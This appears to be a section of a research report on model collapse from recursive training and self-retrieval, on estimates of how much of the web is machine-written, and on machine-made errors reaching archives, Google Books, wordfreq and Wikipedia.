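Perplexity is an average, so it reveals little about rare facts. The clearest test of factual loss is in *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* (Le, 2026), which used 2,000 invented people, each living in one of 50 cities. Because the people were fictional, OPT-125m could not have known about them beforehand. Training sentences such as "X lives in Y" mentioned 200 of them hundreds of times, 800 a few times and 1,000 about once. The last group is similar to the strike that appeared in a single newspaper report.

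Each generation trained on 4,000 blocks of text. Some blocks were fresh statements of the true facts, standing in for human writing, and the previous model had written the rest. Le ran each lineage for ten generations, three times over, and then tested which of the 50 cities the model thought most likely for each person. In some lineages every generation restarted from Meta's original model, while in others it continued from its predecessor. The average accuracy over generations six to ten was:

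| Fresh text in each generation | Restarting from the original model | Continuing from the previous model |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 11% | 36% |
| 30% | 19% | 65% |
| 50% | 32% | 81% |
| 100% | 55% | not tested |

Accuracy fell mainly for the less-mentioned people. Le reports that it barely declined for the 200 most-mentioned people, a tenth of the population. Excluding them from the results for the restarting lineages implies that accuracy for everyone else fell from about 50 per cent with entirely fresh text to about 10 per cent when 30 per cent was fresh. With 10 per cent fresh text, it was close to the 2 per cent expected from guessing.

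Models that continued training from their predecessors did much better, because each one added what it learned from its training text to what its predecessor had learned. Two of these lineages even did better than the models trained only on fresh text. This advantage may not carry over to ordinary prose. When Le repeated the comparison on abstracts of computer science papers, continued training made the models worse at predicting rare words, and they were still getting worse after ten generations.

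Le describes the loss with a simple equation. In the long run, the share of facts that the models hold is

q = φ / (1 − (1 − φ)·σ),

where φ is the chance that the fresh text supplies a fact and σ is the chance that machine-written text passes on a fact that the previous model held. Suppose the fresh text supplies a given fact 10 per cent of the time. If machine-written text passes it on half the time, the models will hold 18 per cent of such facts. If it does so 90 per cent of the time, they will hold 53 per cent. Without any fresh text, the share falls to zero unless copying is perfect. For history, fresh text about an event can only mean surviving documents that developers put back into the corpus, because nobody can write another newspaper report in 1874.

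The equation fits the restarting lineages but not the ones that carried their learning forward. A fuller version allows facts to change, as when someone moves to another city. Le changed 40 per cent of the home cities between generations and kept 30 per cent of the text fresh. The restarting models then gave an outdated city for 8 per cent of people and the continuing models for 21 per cent, compared with at most 3 per cent for models trained only on fresh text. A chain of models could likewise go on repeating an old date or death toll after historians had corrected it.

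Le also compared these experiments with a calculation that assumed rare words were lost only through random sampling. In simple models that only counted three-word sequences, trained on books by Darwin and Melville, about a fifth of rare words survived twelve generations without fresh text. The calculation predicted their survival to within three percentage points. For OPT-125m on WikiText-2, it predicted that 33 per cent would survive ten generations, but 59 per cent did. This is probably because every generation restarted from Meta's model, whose earlier training had included many of the words. Earlier training can therefore slow the loss, provided that it covered the subject.

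The invented people are not part of real history, and Le did not measure whether the models still wrote fluently about them. Keisha, Wu and colleagues came closest to testing both historical knowledge and fluency in *Knowledge Collapse in LLMs* (2025). They repeatedly fine-tuned Gemma 3 1B, a one-billion-parameter Google model, on mixtures of Wikipedia text and the model's own continuations. They then tested it with 100 multiple-choice questions in each of five subjects, including US history, world history and world religions.

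Accuracy declined before fluency did. When a quarter or a half of the training text was synthetic, the models went through a stage where they confidently gave wrong answers in the right format. When all of it was synthetic, they soon broke down into repetition and then gibberish. One US history question was about what the Spanish wanted in the Americas. With 25 per cent synthetic text, the fourth-generation model still chose the correct answer, expanding Spanish territory. By the sixth generation, it answered that they were escaping oppression at home, with a probability of 0.94.

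This finding is suggestive, but it has weaknesses as evidence about historical memory. The question came with a passage about Hernando Cortés that contained the answer, so the model may have lost the ability to read the passage rather than a fact about the Spanish empire. The wording of the prompt also affected how quickly accuracy declined. In US history, with half the text synthetic, accuracy fell to the level of guessing around the sixth generation when the prompt contained worked examples, and around the eighth when it asked for a short answer. It is also unexplained why the starting model got the Cortés question wrong in the all-synthetic run, when the same unmodified model answered it correctly in the other two runs.

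Two larger models declined much more gently in *Demystifying Mixed Outcomes of Self-Training* (Nakamura, Kiyomaru and colleagues, 2026), which tested versions of the open model OLMo 2 with 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. In each of three rounds, a model wrote a billion tokens and then trained on them. When the models wrote without a prompt, the smaller one's average score on six tests fell from 59.9 to 58.6, and the larger one's from 65.3 to 63.6.

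Among those tests, Natural Questions comes closest to measuring factual recall, since it consists of questions that people typed into a search engine. The smaller model's score fell from 29.0 to 26.0, so it lost about a tenth of its correct answers. Its score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, fell by only 0.4 points. Recall may decline before recognition does, but the larger model lost 1.5 points on both tests. A billion tokens is also a tiny addition to the trillions these models had already trained on.

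*Recursive LLM Degradation in Biomedical Question Answering* (2026) compares models trained on their predecessors' answers with models trained on human answers every time. The models trained on their predecessors' answers became less accurate at naming diseases and chemicals, and the source text supported fewer of their answers. None of these experiments directly tests whether models lose rare names, dates and events from the documented past. Together they make it plausible that obscure facts would be lost first and that a reader would not notice the loss from the prose.

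### Selection and source documents

Developers who make synthetic data on purpose usually choose what the model writes about, give it material to work from and discard poor results, instead of using its output unfiltered. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* examined one round of such training. At larger data budgets, a mixture of one third rephrased web text and two thirds ordinary web text reached the same loss five to ten times faster than ordinary web text alone. Rephrased text alone brought no such gain, and textbook-style material that a model wrote without a source page gave notably worse results on many subjects.

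When a model rephrases a newspaper report of a strike, it works from the report itself. It may get a name wrong, but the next rewrite starts from the report again, so the mistake need not build up. In a recursive loop, the next account of the strike comes from whatever the last model retained. Rephrasing therefore depends on somebody keeping the source. The gains from rephrased text are in average loss, not in the recall of rare names and dates.

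Nakamura and colleagues similarly argue that when studies find models improving by training on their own output, the gains come from human-designed procedures, such as carefully written prompts and quality filters, that bring in outside knowledge. A control experiment supports this view. Training on a billion tokens of real text with the same settings raised the smaller OLMo model's average from 59.9 to 60.6, so the settings did not cause the decline.

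Filtering can also speed up the loss of rare content. Le had OPT-125m generate twice as much text as needed and kept the half to which the model assigned the highest probability. After ten generations, 5 per cent of rare words survived, compared with 57 per cent when Le kept a random half. Lucie's developers used the same principle to filter old newspapers by perplexity, but only once and on human text. A single pass may do little harm. Nakamura and colleagues sorted one round of synthetic text into low, middle and high perplexity, and the average score after training was between 59.5 and 59.9 whichever group they trained on.

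One alternative is to favour surprising text, meaning text to which the model assigns a low probability. *Learning by Surprise* (2024) reports that this worked at least as well as adding human data, without the need to identify who had written each text. But a surprising sentence may be a rare fact or a new mistake. In Le's experiments with word-counting models and Darwin's writing, a filter that favoured rare words raised the share of them that survived from 20 to 56 per cent, but perplexity on human text grew even faster than without a filter. Le concludes that the filter kept the rare words by keeping the errors around them.

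Drayson, Yilmaz and Lampos propose using a detector of machine-written text to select training data instead, in *Machine-generated text detection prevents language model collapse*. Le suggests that this works because a detector penalises the features that models overproduce. Neither a detector nor a measure of surprise can establish that the strike took place in 1874 rather than 1878. Someone has to check the claim against a document, and Le did not test a filter that does this.

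### When a model looks up its own writing

Systems that search for documents as they answer use retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. Druck and Smith (2026), in *RAG Collapse*, tested what happens when some of those documents are the model's own work. They collected 1,019 questions, along with web pages that ChatGPT or Google's AI Overviews had cited in answering them. Each round of a simulation then had three steps:

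1. The model answered the same question ten times, using the available pages.
2. It expanded one or more of those answers into an online article.
3. The new articles replaced some of the pages or joined the pool from which the model retrieved its sources.

Druck and Smith counted a question as collapsed when all ten answers named the same things, such as the same restaurants or games. If the question did not call for a list, every pair of answers they compared had to be paraphrases of each other. By this definition, 1,216 of 1,528 simulations (79.6 per cent) collapsed. When they added no model-written articles, the answers varied only as much as expected by chance.

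The three versions of the experiment differed in how quickly the model's articles took over. In the harshest, they replaced every source after the first round, and 88 per cent of the questions that called for a list collapsed. Replacing one source per round gave the same rate. In the most realistic version, the original pages stayed in the pool and a search picked from both them and the new articles, but the rate was still 77 per cent. Keeping the originals resembles accumulation, but it gave much less protection here than in training, because the model reads only a few retrieved passages at a time.

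The models also cited their own articles far more often than anyone else's. In the version with one replacement per round, the model in the second round cited its own article 39 per cent of the time, other pages that a detector classified as machine-written 9 per cent of the time, and human-written pages 7 per cent of the time. Some of this gap reflects quality, since the model's articles answered the question more directly. But even among sources with top marks for directness, organisation and relevance, the model cited its own 38 per cent of the time and the originals 13 per cent. OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 all collapsed often, Gemini somewhat less than the others.

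Items that appeared in only a few of the first ten answers were very likely to vanish. Of the items that all ten mentioned, 7 to 10 per cent had also disappeared by the end. For a question about the best video games ever made, *Half-Life* went from appearing in all ten answers to none. Repeated runs on a question about popular streamers ended with different lists, so chance partly determined which names survived.

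Druck and Smith, who work for Graphite Growth, drew many of their questions from the product and brand comparisons that interest marketers. They left out factual questions, reasoning that answers to a question with one correct answer should be the same. Their results therefore do not show that a system would get the date of the strike wrong. They are more relevant to a question such as which strikes of the 1870s mattered most. A small strike that appeared in one answer out of ten would probably disappear from the answers, and a user would have little reason to ask about it.

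The simulations also do not show that this kind of collapse is happening in deployed systems, which may already filter or diversify their search results. They added no new human writing and guaranteed that the model's articles would at least enter the pool. Unlike collapse in training, this kind should be reversible. The model does not change, so if someone removed the generated pages from the search results, it could draw on the original pages again, as long as they still existed.

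### How close the experiments come to real training

The clearest evidence of factual loss comes from experiments on models with 125 million and one billion parameters, far smaller than the leading commercial systems. Nakamura and colleagues' 13-billion-parameter model also got worse, though only slightly, so size alone does not remove the problem. Nobody has run ten generations of full training at commercial scale, which would be extremely expensive. In *Toward Evaluating Model Collapse in LLMs*, Minchev, Alexandrov and colleagues describe research on whether collapse occurs and how severe it is as fragmented, with different measures and no standard tools.

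Most of the experiments also use a closed loop, in which a single line of models trains on its own output. People who publish machine-written text on the web usually give the model a topic, often supply facts, and sometimes correct the result. Their text should therefore be more informative than text a model produces without a prompt. Different models may also lose different facts, in which case a mixture of their output would preserve more than the output of any one model. But the models have learned from much the same sources, so their omissions probably overlap.

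Some features of the experiments make their results too optimistic. Sampling at a temperature of 1 preserves more variety than ordinary use does, and in the *Nature* experiment every generation received human text as prompts. Le's restarting models could still draw on what they learned in Meta's original training, but a new model trained from scratch can learn from old documents only if they are in its corpus.

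*ForTIFAI* (2025) is closer to practice in one respect, because its corpus grows at every generation and mixes real and synthetic text while the real share falls. To measure historical loss directly, researchers could use such a design with a set of real events, count the surviving documents that mention each event, and test every generation of the model on those events. They would also need a realistic proportion of machine-written text, because Le's results differ greatly between 50 and 90 per cent and the researchers in all these experiments chose the proportion themselves.

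## How much of the web is now machine-written

Few machine-written web pages are labeled, so researchers estimate how common they are by running detection software on a sample of pages. The most careful studies also account for the software's mistakes.

The largest study, by Visokay and colleagues, put the machine-written share of web pages at about 24 per cent in August 2026. They drew 5.1 million pages from 71 Common Crawl snapshots, starting in January 2019. Many of the pages they count also contain human work, because the figure includes text that a person wrote and a language model then revised. They left out the roughly 42 per cent of Common Crawl pages that have fewer than 500 characters of main text, such as menus and login screens.

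The machine-written share has grown faster over time. It rose by 0.2 percentage points a year until February 2023, 4.6 points a year over the next two years, and 8.1 points a year from January 2025 to August 2026.

### Where the machine-written pages are

Machine-written text is spread very unevenly across the web. Visokay and colleagues give these estimates for August 2026:

| Pages | Machine-written share |
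|---|---|
| English only | 32.8% |
| English and another language | 20.2% |
| No English | 17.0% |
| .com addresses | 29.5% |
| .net | 20.4% |
| .org | 14.6% |
| .edu | 6.1% |
| .gov | 5.8% |
| Most central domains | 11.6% |
| Least central domains | 27.5% |
| 300 words or more | 30.2% |
| Under 150 words | 15.2% |

Centrality here means PageRank, which is high for domains that many other high-scoring domains link to. The most central group consists of about 900 domains, including WordPress.org, the Internet Archive and Harvard. The least central group contains nine tenths of all domains, including those of a Swedish rabbit breeder, a Florida Elks Lodge and a German hair salon. The two least central of the six groups hold 70 per cent of the pages and account for 79 per cent of the growth since December 2021.

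These differences mostly remain after adjusting for language, page length and centrality. If every type of address had the same mix of all three, the figure for .com would fall to 26.4 per cent and the figure for .gov would rise to 7.5 per cent. The adjusted .gov figure is less certain because it relies on model estimates for many combinations that are rare among government pages.

### From flagged pages to a true share

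A detector makes two kinds of mistake, and each has its own measure. Sensitivity is the share of machine-written texts that the detector flags, and specificity is the share of human-written texts that it correctly leaves alone. If both are known, a standard formula turns the flagged share into an estimate of prevalence, the true share:

prevalence = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

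Visokay and colleagues measured specificity on 30 crawls from before 2022, when almost any flagged page would be a false alarm. Their main detector, the free version of the commercial product Pangram, flagged 4.5 per cent of English-only pages in those crawls, which gives a specificity of 0.955. They measured sensitivity on texts of known origin, and the detector caught 72.5 per cent of the fully machine-written English texts that were not in its training data.

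Suppose that this detector flags 250 out of 1,000 English pages. The formula gives

(0.25 + 0.955 − 1) / (0.725 + 0.955 − 1) = 0.205 / 0.68 ≈ 0.30,

so about 300 of the pages are machine-written. The detector flags roughly 218 of those and, by mistake, 32 of the 700 human ones. If it flagged only 100 pages, the same formula would give about 80. With these error rates, a raw count is too high when the true share is below about 14 per cent and too low when it is above that.

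Visokay and colleagues used a more elaborate model, which combines two detectors, lets their error rates vary with language and type of page, and allows those rates to shift once after 2021. It puts the August 2026 share between 22.9 and 24.4 per cent with 95 per cent probability, but that narrow range depends on the assumption of a single shift. Without any shift the estimate is 27.7 per cent, although that version fits the data much worse. In a small pilot that let the detectors' specificity drift gradually, the estimate ranged from 9 to 22 per cent.

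No crawl since 2022 is known to be free of machine-written text, so a rise in flagged pages could mean more machine-written pages or more false alarms, for instance if people have begun to write like chatbots. False alarms can be measured on older pages, though. Visokay and colleagues ran 20,100 pages from before 2022 through Pangram's newest commercial detector, which flagged only two.

The 24 per cent figure rests mainly on Pangram, because their second detector, Binoculars, added little. Binoculars measures how predictable a text is to a pair of language models. In recent crawls it flagged only 8 to 13 per cent of the texts that Pangram flagged, though it had caught between 34 and 73 per cent of the machine-written texts in the test collections. *DeGenTWeb* (He and Govindan, 2026) offers a likely reason. He and Govindan built a classifier on Binoculars, and it detected none of the 67 websites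 they made in September 2026 with the website builder Wix, and none of their test sites written by GPT-6 Sol or Claude Opus 5.5. When they used Pangram's commercial detector instead, it identified all the Wix sites.

The estimates for smaller groups are rougher still. The main detector caught only 36.3 per cent of machine-written non-English text in a test on the output of 2023 models in a handful of languages. The estimated machine-written share of pages without English ranged from 13.3 to 18.4 per cent depending on the settings, though it stayed well below the English share. The model's 2019 estimate for one centrality group was 4.9 per cent, when the true figure must have been close to zero, so the estimates by centrality could be a few percentage points off.

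### Why other estimates run from 10 to 50 per cent

*How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Pew Research Center, sampled 10,000 English pages from each of 49 Common Crawl snapshots and found signs of machine authorship in 10 per cent of the pages from July 2026. Visokay and colleagues' estimate for English-only pages a month later is more than three times as high, although both teams used the free Pangram detector.

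Correcting for the detector's mistakes would not close this gap. The Pew team used its own cut-off score, at which the detector flagged only about 1 per cent of pages from before ChatGPT. If 32.8 per cent of pages were machine-written, the detector would have had to miss more than 70 per cent of them to flag only 10 per cent of all pages.

The choice of pages and text explains more of the difference. The Pew team gave the detector all the body text of each page, while Visokay and colleagues first stripped out menus and dropped pages with little text. They calculate that without those steps their detector would have flagged 13 to 19 per cent of English pages. Pew's 10 per cent is below that range, not within it as they say, so part of the difference remains unexplained.

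A crawl also includes pages written before chatbots existed. Bestvater and colleagues found a share of 10 per cent across the whole crawl, but 35 per cent among pages with a publication date after ChatGPT's release. The two figures are consistent if about a quarter of the pages in the crawl were that recent.

*The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet* (Dolezal, Alam and colleagues, 2026) found that the machine-written share of new English pages rose from close to zero before ChatGPT to about 35 per cent by mid-2025. The study took pages from the month the Internet Archive first captured them and ran the longest paragraph of each through a commercial version of Pangram. It used only one page per site, so a hair salon counted for as much as a national newspaper, which probably raised the result. The match with Pew's 35 per cent is partly a coincidence, because Pew's figure covers everything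 dated since November 2022, including pages from 2023, when machine-written text was still much less common.

The highest of these estimates comes from Graphite, the marketing firm that employs Druck and Smith, who ran the simulations of models retrieving their own articles. Graphite's *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans* covers 55,400 English articles published between January 2020 and March 2026. The machine-written share of new articles was 36 per cent a year after ChatGPT's release and 48 per cent after two years, and it has stayed near 50 per cent since early 2025. That is well below a 2022 estimate by Europol, the European Union's police agency, that AI would generate 90 per cent of online content by 2026, as reported in Axios' *AI writing hasn't overwhelmed the web yet* (2025).

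Graphite averaged the results of three commercial detectors. Each wrongly flagged less than 2 per cent of articles from before ChatGPT and missed on average less than 2 per cent of the articles that Graphite had models write as a test. Correcting for such small errors would barely change the result. But no human had edited the test articles. In practice, the boundary between human and machine writing is blurred because a writer may use a model for the outline, the draft or the final edit, as Axios' *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online* (2026) points out. Visokay and colleagues tested detectors on 258 texts that people had written together with a model, and found that the free Pangram detector flagged 94 per cent and Binoculars 34 per cent.

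He and Govindan avoided some of this trouble by classifying whole websites. They took 15 pages from each of 117,069 English sites and tested whether most of the site's prose was machine-written. Mistakes on single pages tend to cancel out, and in tests the method misclassified only 0.12 per cent of human-written sites. Among sites new to their Common Crawl sample, the share that were mostly machine-written rose from 2.0 per cent in late 2022 to 25.0 per cent in early 2025, then fell to 20.9 per cent between January and July 2026. He and Govindan suspect that the share fell because Binoculars misses text from newer models, so they treat their results as lower bounds.

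| Study | What it counted | Date | Machine-written share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visokay and colleagues | Pages in any language with enough text | August 2026 | 24% |
| Visokay and colleagues | English-only pages with enough text | August 2026 | 33% |
| Bestvater and colleagues | All English pages | July 2026 | 10% |
| Bestvater and colleagues | English pages dated after ChatGPT's release | July 2026 | 35% |
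| Dolezal and colleagues | Newly archived English pages, one per site | Mid-2025 | 35% |
| He and Govindan | New English sites that are mostly machine-written | January to July 2026 | 21% |
| Graphite | New English articles that are mostly machine-written | Early 2026 | 50% |

He and Govindan list a 2025 study by the search-marketing company Ahrefs whose title gives a higher figure, 74 per cent. That figure is for new pages that "include" AI content, which is a much looser test than being mostly machine-written.

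The estimates in the table are less independent than they appear. Every study except He and Govindan's used some version of Pangram, so a flaw in that product would affect nearly all of them. Only Visokay and colleagues corrected their figures for both false positives and false negatives.

Graphite's plateau may seem to conflict with the accelerating growth that Visokay and colleagues found. It need not, because one is a share of new articles and the other a share of everything online. Suppose that a fifth of all pages are new each year and that half of the new ones are machine-written. The overall share then rises each year by

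0.2 × (50 − current share),

which is 8 points a year when the current share is 10 per cent and 5 points when it is 25. It would keep climbing towards 50 per cent for years after the plateau, but more and more slowly. The measured growth was faster after January 2025 than before. The low starting point in 2023 accounts for some of that. People may also be adding or replacing pages faster, or using models more for the shop and service pages that Graphite leaves out.

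Graphite attributes the plateau to publishers finding that machine-written articles did badly in search. A study by He and Govindan found little sign of this on Bing in 2025. In 44 per cent of its 10,000 how-to searches, at least one of the top ten results was a mostly machine-written site. Mostly machine-written sites had a median rank of 12, compared with 11 for other sites.

### What changes on the page

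Dolezal and colleagues also tested six common beliefs about what machine-written text does to the web. In a survey of 853 American adults, most respondents agreed with each one. For each belief, the researchers chose a measure, calculated it for each month's sample of pages, and checked whether it rose or fell with the machine-written share.

| Belief | Monthly measure | Correlation | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
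| The range of ideas shrinks | Similarity of meaning between pages | 0.47 | 0.004 |
| False claims increase | Share of checked claims found false | −0.19 | 0.27 |
| Writing becomes more cheerful | Share of pages with a positive tone | 0.56 | 0.0003 |
| Pages link to fewer sources | Outbound links per 1,000 words | −0.12 | 0.48 |
| Text gets longer but emptier | How far software can compress the text | −0.02 | 0.89 |
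| Individual styles disappear | Overlap in three-character sequences | 0.24 | 0.17 |

A p-value is the probability of a correlation at least this strong if there were no real link. Only the results for range of ideas and for tone fall below the usual threshold of 0.05, and both would remain significant after a standard adjustment for running six tests. But anything else that changed steadily between 2022 and 2025 would also correlate with the machine-written share.

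A direct comparison of the pages is more convincing. Machine-written pages had an average similarity score of 0.070, against 0.053 for human-written ones, and were about twice as positive in tone. Their purpose may explain part of these differences. He and Govindan found that 80 per cent of mostly machine-written sites had a clear financial motive, compared with 60 per cent of other sites. People selling something tend to write positively and in similar ways.

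The four negative results are weak evidence that nothing changed. With about 33 months of data, only a correlation stronger than roughly 0.34 would have passed the threshold. The correlation for writing style was in the direction people expected, and shared three-character sequences are a crude measure of style.

The test for false claims deserves the most caution. GPT-4o-mini, a language model, extracted up to five checkable claims from each page, and 50 people recruited online looked them up. Each person checked five pages in about 41 minutes, which left less than two minutes per claim for anyone with the full 25. The Decoder's *Researchers find AI text is making the internet more uniform* calculates that the test covered only about 250 websites, or seven or eight a month. Only claims the checkers could refute counted as errors. Jonas Dolezal told the news site 404 Media that AI might still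 be adding claims nobody can verify.

Obscure history contains many such claims. If a page gave the wrong year for an 1874 mill strike, a checker with a search engine and two minutes would probably have chosen "not enough evidence", and the mistake would not have appeared in the results.

### Pages about the past

None of these studies gives a figure for pages about history. They divide the web by language, address, links, length or kind of site, but not by historical subject, so they give only indirect evidence of how much writing about the past comes from machines.

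Universities and government bodies publish many digitised documents, and their sites have some of the lowest shares of machine-written text. Pew's uncorrected figures show the same pattern, with around 1 per cent of .edu and .gov pages flagged as machine-written in early 2026, compared with 9 per cent of .com pages. A local history society's site is more likely to be among the poorly connected domains where machine-written text has spread fastest. However, He and Govindan found that personal and organisational sites are seldom mostly machine-written, so an amateur historian's pages may be less affected than this suggests. Short history articles written to attract advertising are probably more likely to be machine-written.

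New documents matter too, because later historians will use today's local news. Visokay and colleagues cite an audit by Russell and colleagues of 186,000 articles that 1,500 American newspapers published in the summer of 2025. About 9 per cent showed signs of AI use, mostly in small local outlets.

Common Crawl's past snapshots still contain older writing, and 30 of the 71 that Visokay and colleagues sampled date from before 2022. Growth rates can be used to estimate roughly that less than a tenth of the page captures in all 71 combined are machine-written. However, many of those captures repeat the same page, and a developer who wants recent text will favour the recent crawls.

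On the live web, machine-written text sometimes replaces older material. He and Govindan examined 34,172 sites with pages from both before and after ChatGPT's release. On 14 per cent of them, the later pages looked distinctly more machine-written, about fourteen times the share expected by chance. Other sites have changed owners. In 1997, CGS.org belonged to a nonprofit, the Center for Governmental Studies, but it later hosted generic posts on subjects from the weather to tattoos. Of the 2,470 mostly machine-written sites in the Bing results, two thirds had a page in the Internet Archive from before 2023, so the age of a web address is a poor guide to the age of its text.

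Only 10 to 15 per cent of pages in a crawl contain a publication date in their code, according to the methodology of Pew Research Center's *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*. That is 1,000 to 1,500 pages in a monthly sample of 10,000, and the 35 per cent estimate uses only those published after November 2022. Dated pages are also not typical of the web as a whole. Some of the dates are wrong, too. He and Govindan had to discard some that were later than the day Common Crawl captured the page.

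A developer who finds an undated account of the mill strike in a 2026 crawl, and no copy of it in an older snapshot, cannot tell whether a retired teacher wrote it in 2009 or a chatbot wrote it last month. A detector would help only partly, and it is especially likely to misclassify some old texts as machine-written. He and Govindan's method made this mistake with only a few human-written sites, but one of them hosts the Bible. This is probably because the Bible appears so often in training data that its text is highly predictable to language models.

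## Machine-made errors in archives and reference works

A reader who doubts a web page about the mill strike of 1874 can check it against an archive, a library or an encyclopaedia. Since the release of ChatGPT, archivists, librarians and volunteer editors have reported machine-made errors reaching these sources too. Some are new falsehoods, such as a reference to a letter that nobody wrote, and others are faulty copies of genuine documents.

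### Requests for documents that never existed

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), whose archives researchers use heavily, warned in its *Important notice* that chatbots may invent catalogue numbers, descriptions of documents and even platforms. Library Learning Space (2026) dates the notice to December 2025. Vergano's *AI Slop Is Spurring Record Requests for Imaginary Journals* gives two examples, the Journal of International Relief and the International Humanitarian Digital Repository. The ICRC also told researchers that a reference nobody can find does not mean the ICRC is withholding information. It gave no count of cases.

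Archivists usually discover a false reference when someone asks for the document and they cannot find it. A librarian can often check whether a published article exists by looking up the volume and page. But many archival documents exist in only one copy, and a catalogue may describe a whole box of letters without listing each one. A missing letter may be in the wrong folder or in another institution. Sarah Falls of the Library of Virginia told Vergano that it is much harder for her staff to prove that a unique record doesn't exist. Her library estimates that ChatGPT generated 15 per cent of the reference questions it receives by email. Only some of those questions contain invented citations, and the library did not say how many.

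In *AI for Archival Research?*, Doug McQuirter (2026), the reference archivist at the Hagley Museum and Library, reports that chatbots send people to Hagley for items that do not exist and for new acquisitions that the staff have not yet processed. Neither kind of item appears in the catalogue, although the new acquisitions are real. He also reports that chatbots introduce researchers to Hagley collections they had not come across.

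An invented reference leaves the archive unchanged, so the catalogue needs no correction. The ICRC and Hagley direct researchers to the institutions' own databases. The Library of Virginia planned to ask people to vet their sources and disclose any use of AI, and expected to limit the time its staff spend on verification. That limit could lead staff to dismiss requests for genuine but obscure material. If a reader asked for the only surviving letter about a strike but gave a slightly wrong box number, an archivist short of time might reasonably assume the letter was invented.

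An invented reference can reach a web crawler once it appears in a published article. In March 2026, Information Today published a librarian's account of invented citations appearing in Google Scholar, the search engine that other librarians had suggested for checking them. Price (2026), in *One in 277 PubMed-Indexed Papers In 2026 Shows Fabricated References, Says Analysis*, summarises an audit of nearly 2.5 million biomedical papers, which found that fabricated citations had increased twelvefold in two years. Training corpora often include scientific papers, so some of these references have very probably entered one. None of these reports traces a particular invented document into a training corpus.

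The audit is unusual because it gives a rate, one paper in 277 (0.36 per cent), that can be compared with the rate in other years. Even there, the cause of an individual error is uncertain because human and machine mistakes overlap, as researchers told *Nature* (2026). The evidence for archives is much thinner. WCMU's *Michigan librarians say they're being asked to find non-existent references* (2026) reports a growing number of such requests, and Jinio and Lastimosa, in *When AI Answers First, What Happens to Reference Work?*, analysed 19 comments that library workers had left on Reddit. These accounts are good evidence that the problem exists in several places. But they come from people who noticed it and thought it worth reporting, so they cannot show what share of requests are affected or how many false references nobody has tried to look up.

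### Google Books and the end of wordfreq

In April 2024 the news site 404 Media found machine-written books in Google Books by searching for the stock ChatGPT phrase "As of my last knowledge update". The search returned dozens of books. Some were by people writing about chatbots, but most in the first eight pages of results appeared to be machine-written and on other subjects. One guide to marketing on Twitter, published in March 2024, described the company's verification rules as they stood in September 2021, before Elon Musk bought the company and changed them.

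This method finds only books whose publishers left the phrase in, so it misses any book whose publisher checked the text even briefly. It can prove that Google was indexing machine-written books, but not how many.

Historians are particularly interested in Google Books because of its Ngram Viewer, which charts how often words and phrases appear in scanned books from 1500 onwards. Google said that none of the books 404 Media had identified had affected those charts. This was almost certainly true at the time, because the charts stopped at 2019. Google did not promise to exclude such books from later versions, and it did not remove the flagged ones. Alex Hanna of the Distributed AI Research Institute predicted that the viewer would probably become unusable within a few years, and that Google would train new models on the books. The second prediction is plausible, but the article contains no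 evidence that Google had done this.

A book from 2024 should not distort a chart of the language of 1874, if Google has dated it correctly. But a future historian who wants to know when people began to use an expression in the 2020s would be counting its appearances in chatbot text along with those in human writing.

In September 2024, Robyn Speer gave up on updating wordfreq, a free software library she had created to estimate how common words are in more than 40 languages. It drew on Wikipedia, news, books, social media and web text. In a notice that Tesio reposted as *Why wordfreq will not be updated*, Speer explained that the data would stop at 2021 because she thought nobody had reliable information about how humans had used language since then. She gave the example of "delve", which ChatGPT uses so much that the word's overall frequency had risen about tenfold. Web data had always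 contained spam, but Speer considered the earlier spam manageable and often easy to identify, according to Research Live's *Language research project ceases as generative AI has ‘polluted the data’*.

The notice does not measure how much of the data was machine-written, and Speer had other reasons for stopping besides pollution. Twitter and Reddit had ended free access to their data in 2023, which cut off a source of conversational language. She also disliked what had become of her field and did not want to do anything that people might confuse with generative AI, so she might have stopped even without the pollution.

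Of these cases, wordfreq has the clearest connection to training data, because its web text came from OSCAR, a multilingual collection filtered from Common Crawl that developers also use to train language models. Speer stopped trusting this text and froze the data, which preserves the record of word use up to 2021 but leaves out later years.

### Wikipedias without enough editors

Developers value Wikipedia highly as training text, but some of its more than 300 language editions have almost nobody to check what goes into them.

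Wikimedia's Language Committee agreed to close the Greenlandic edition of Wikipedia on 12 September 2025. *Closure of Greenlandic Wikipedia*, a committee member's explanation of the decision, reports that about 60,000 people speak Greenlandic but only one or two Greenlandic users had contributed in twenty years. Most articles were short or unintelligible. Machine translation had frequently produced nonsense that could misrepresent the language, and the only active administrator, who had academic expertise in Greenlandic, had to find and delete it. The committee allowed the remaining content to move to the Incubator, a site for editions that are not yet viable.

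The Greenlandic edition of Wikipedia had problems besides machine-written text. It had never attracted a community, and people in Greenland seemed to view it unfavourably. Some of the nonsense in it came from early experimental translation software, so even a corpus that ends in 2022 might contain it. Developers often collect all the language editions of Wikipedia together, so some models have probably trained on these articles. The committee did not say in its explanation whether any had, and deleting a page from Wikipedia does not remove it from copies that developers have already downloaded.

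The largest Wikipedia editions have responded with rules. English Wikipedia introduced fast deletion for machine-written articles in August 2025, though this still requires solid evidence that a model wrote the article. In March 2026, English Wikipedia also prohibited using language models to write or rewrite article content. The Decoder's *German Wikipedia bans AI-generated content* reports that German Wikipedia adopted a ban by 208 votes to 108 in February 2026. Since October 2026, Wikipedia's editing software has displayed a warning, in every language, when someone pastes in text with hidden traces of a major chatbot, but like the search for ChatGPT's stock phrase, this mainly catches careless users.

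Both bans make an exception for translation, and the best-documented errors occurred in translations. The Open Knowledge Association (OKA), a nonprofit, pays people to translate Wikipedia articles with the help of language models. 404 Media's *AI Translations Are Adding ‘Hallucinations’ to Wikipedia Articles* reports errors that a volunteer editor, Ilyas Lebleu, found in some of these translations. A draft about the French noble family La Bourdonnaye cited a page of a book for the family's origins, but Lebleu found that the page did not mention them. An article on the French Senate election of 1879 had gained paragraphs whose sources were about something else. Lebleu checked the first few translations on a list to avoid picking out bad cases, but the sample is too small to estimate an error rate.

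The editors decided to block OKA translators individually rather than ban OKA. A translator who has received four warnings within six months for text that failed verification is blocked after one more. Other editors may then delete that translator's work without checking each article, unless someone takes responsibility for it.

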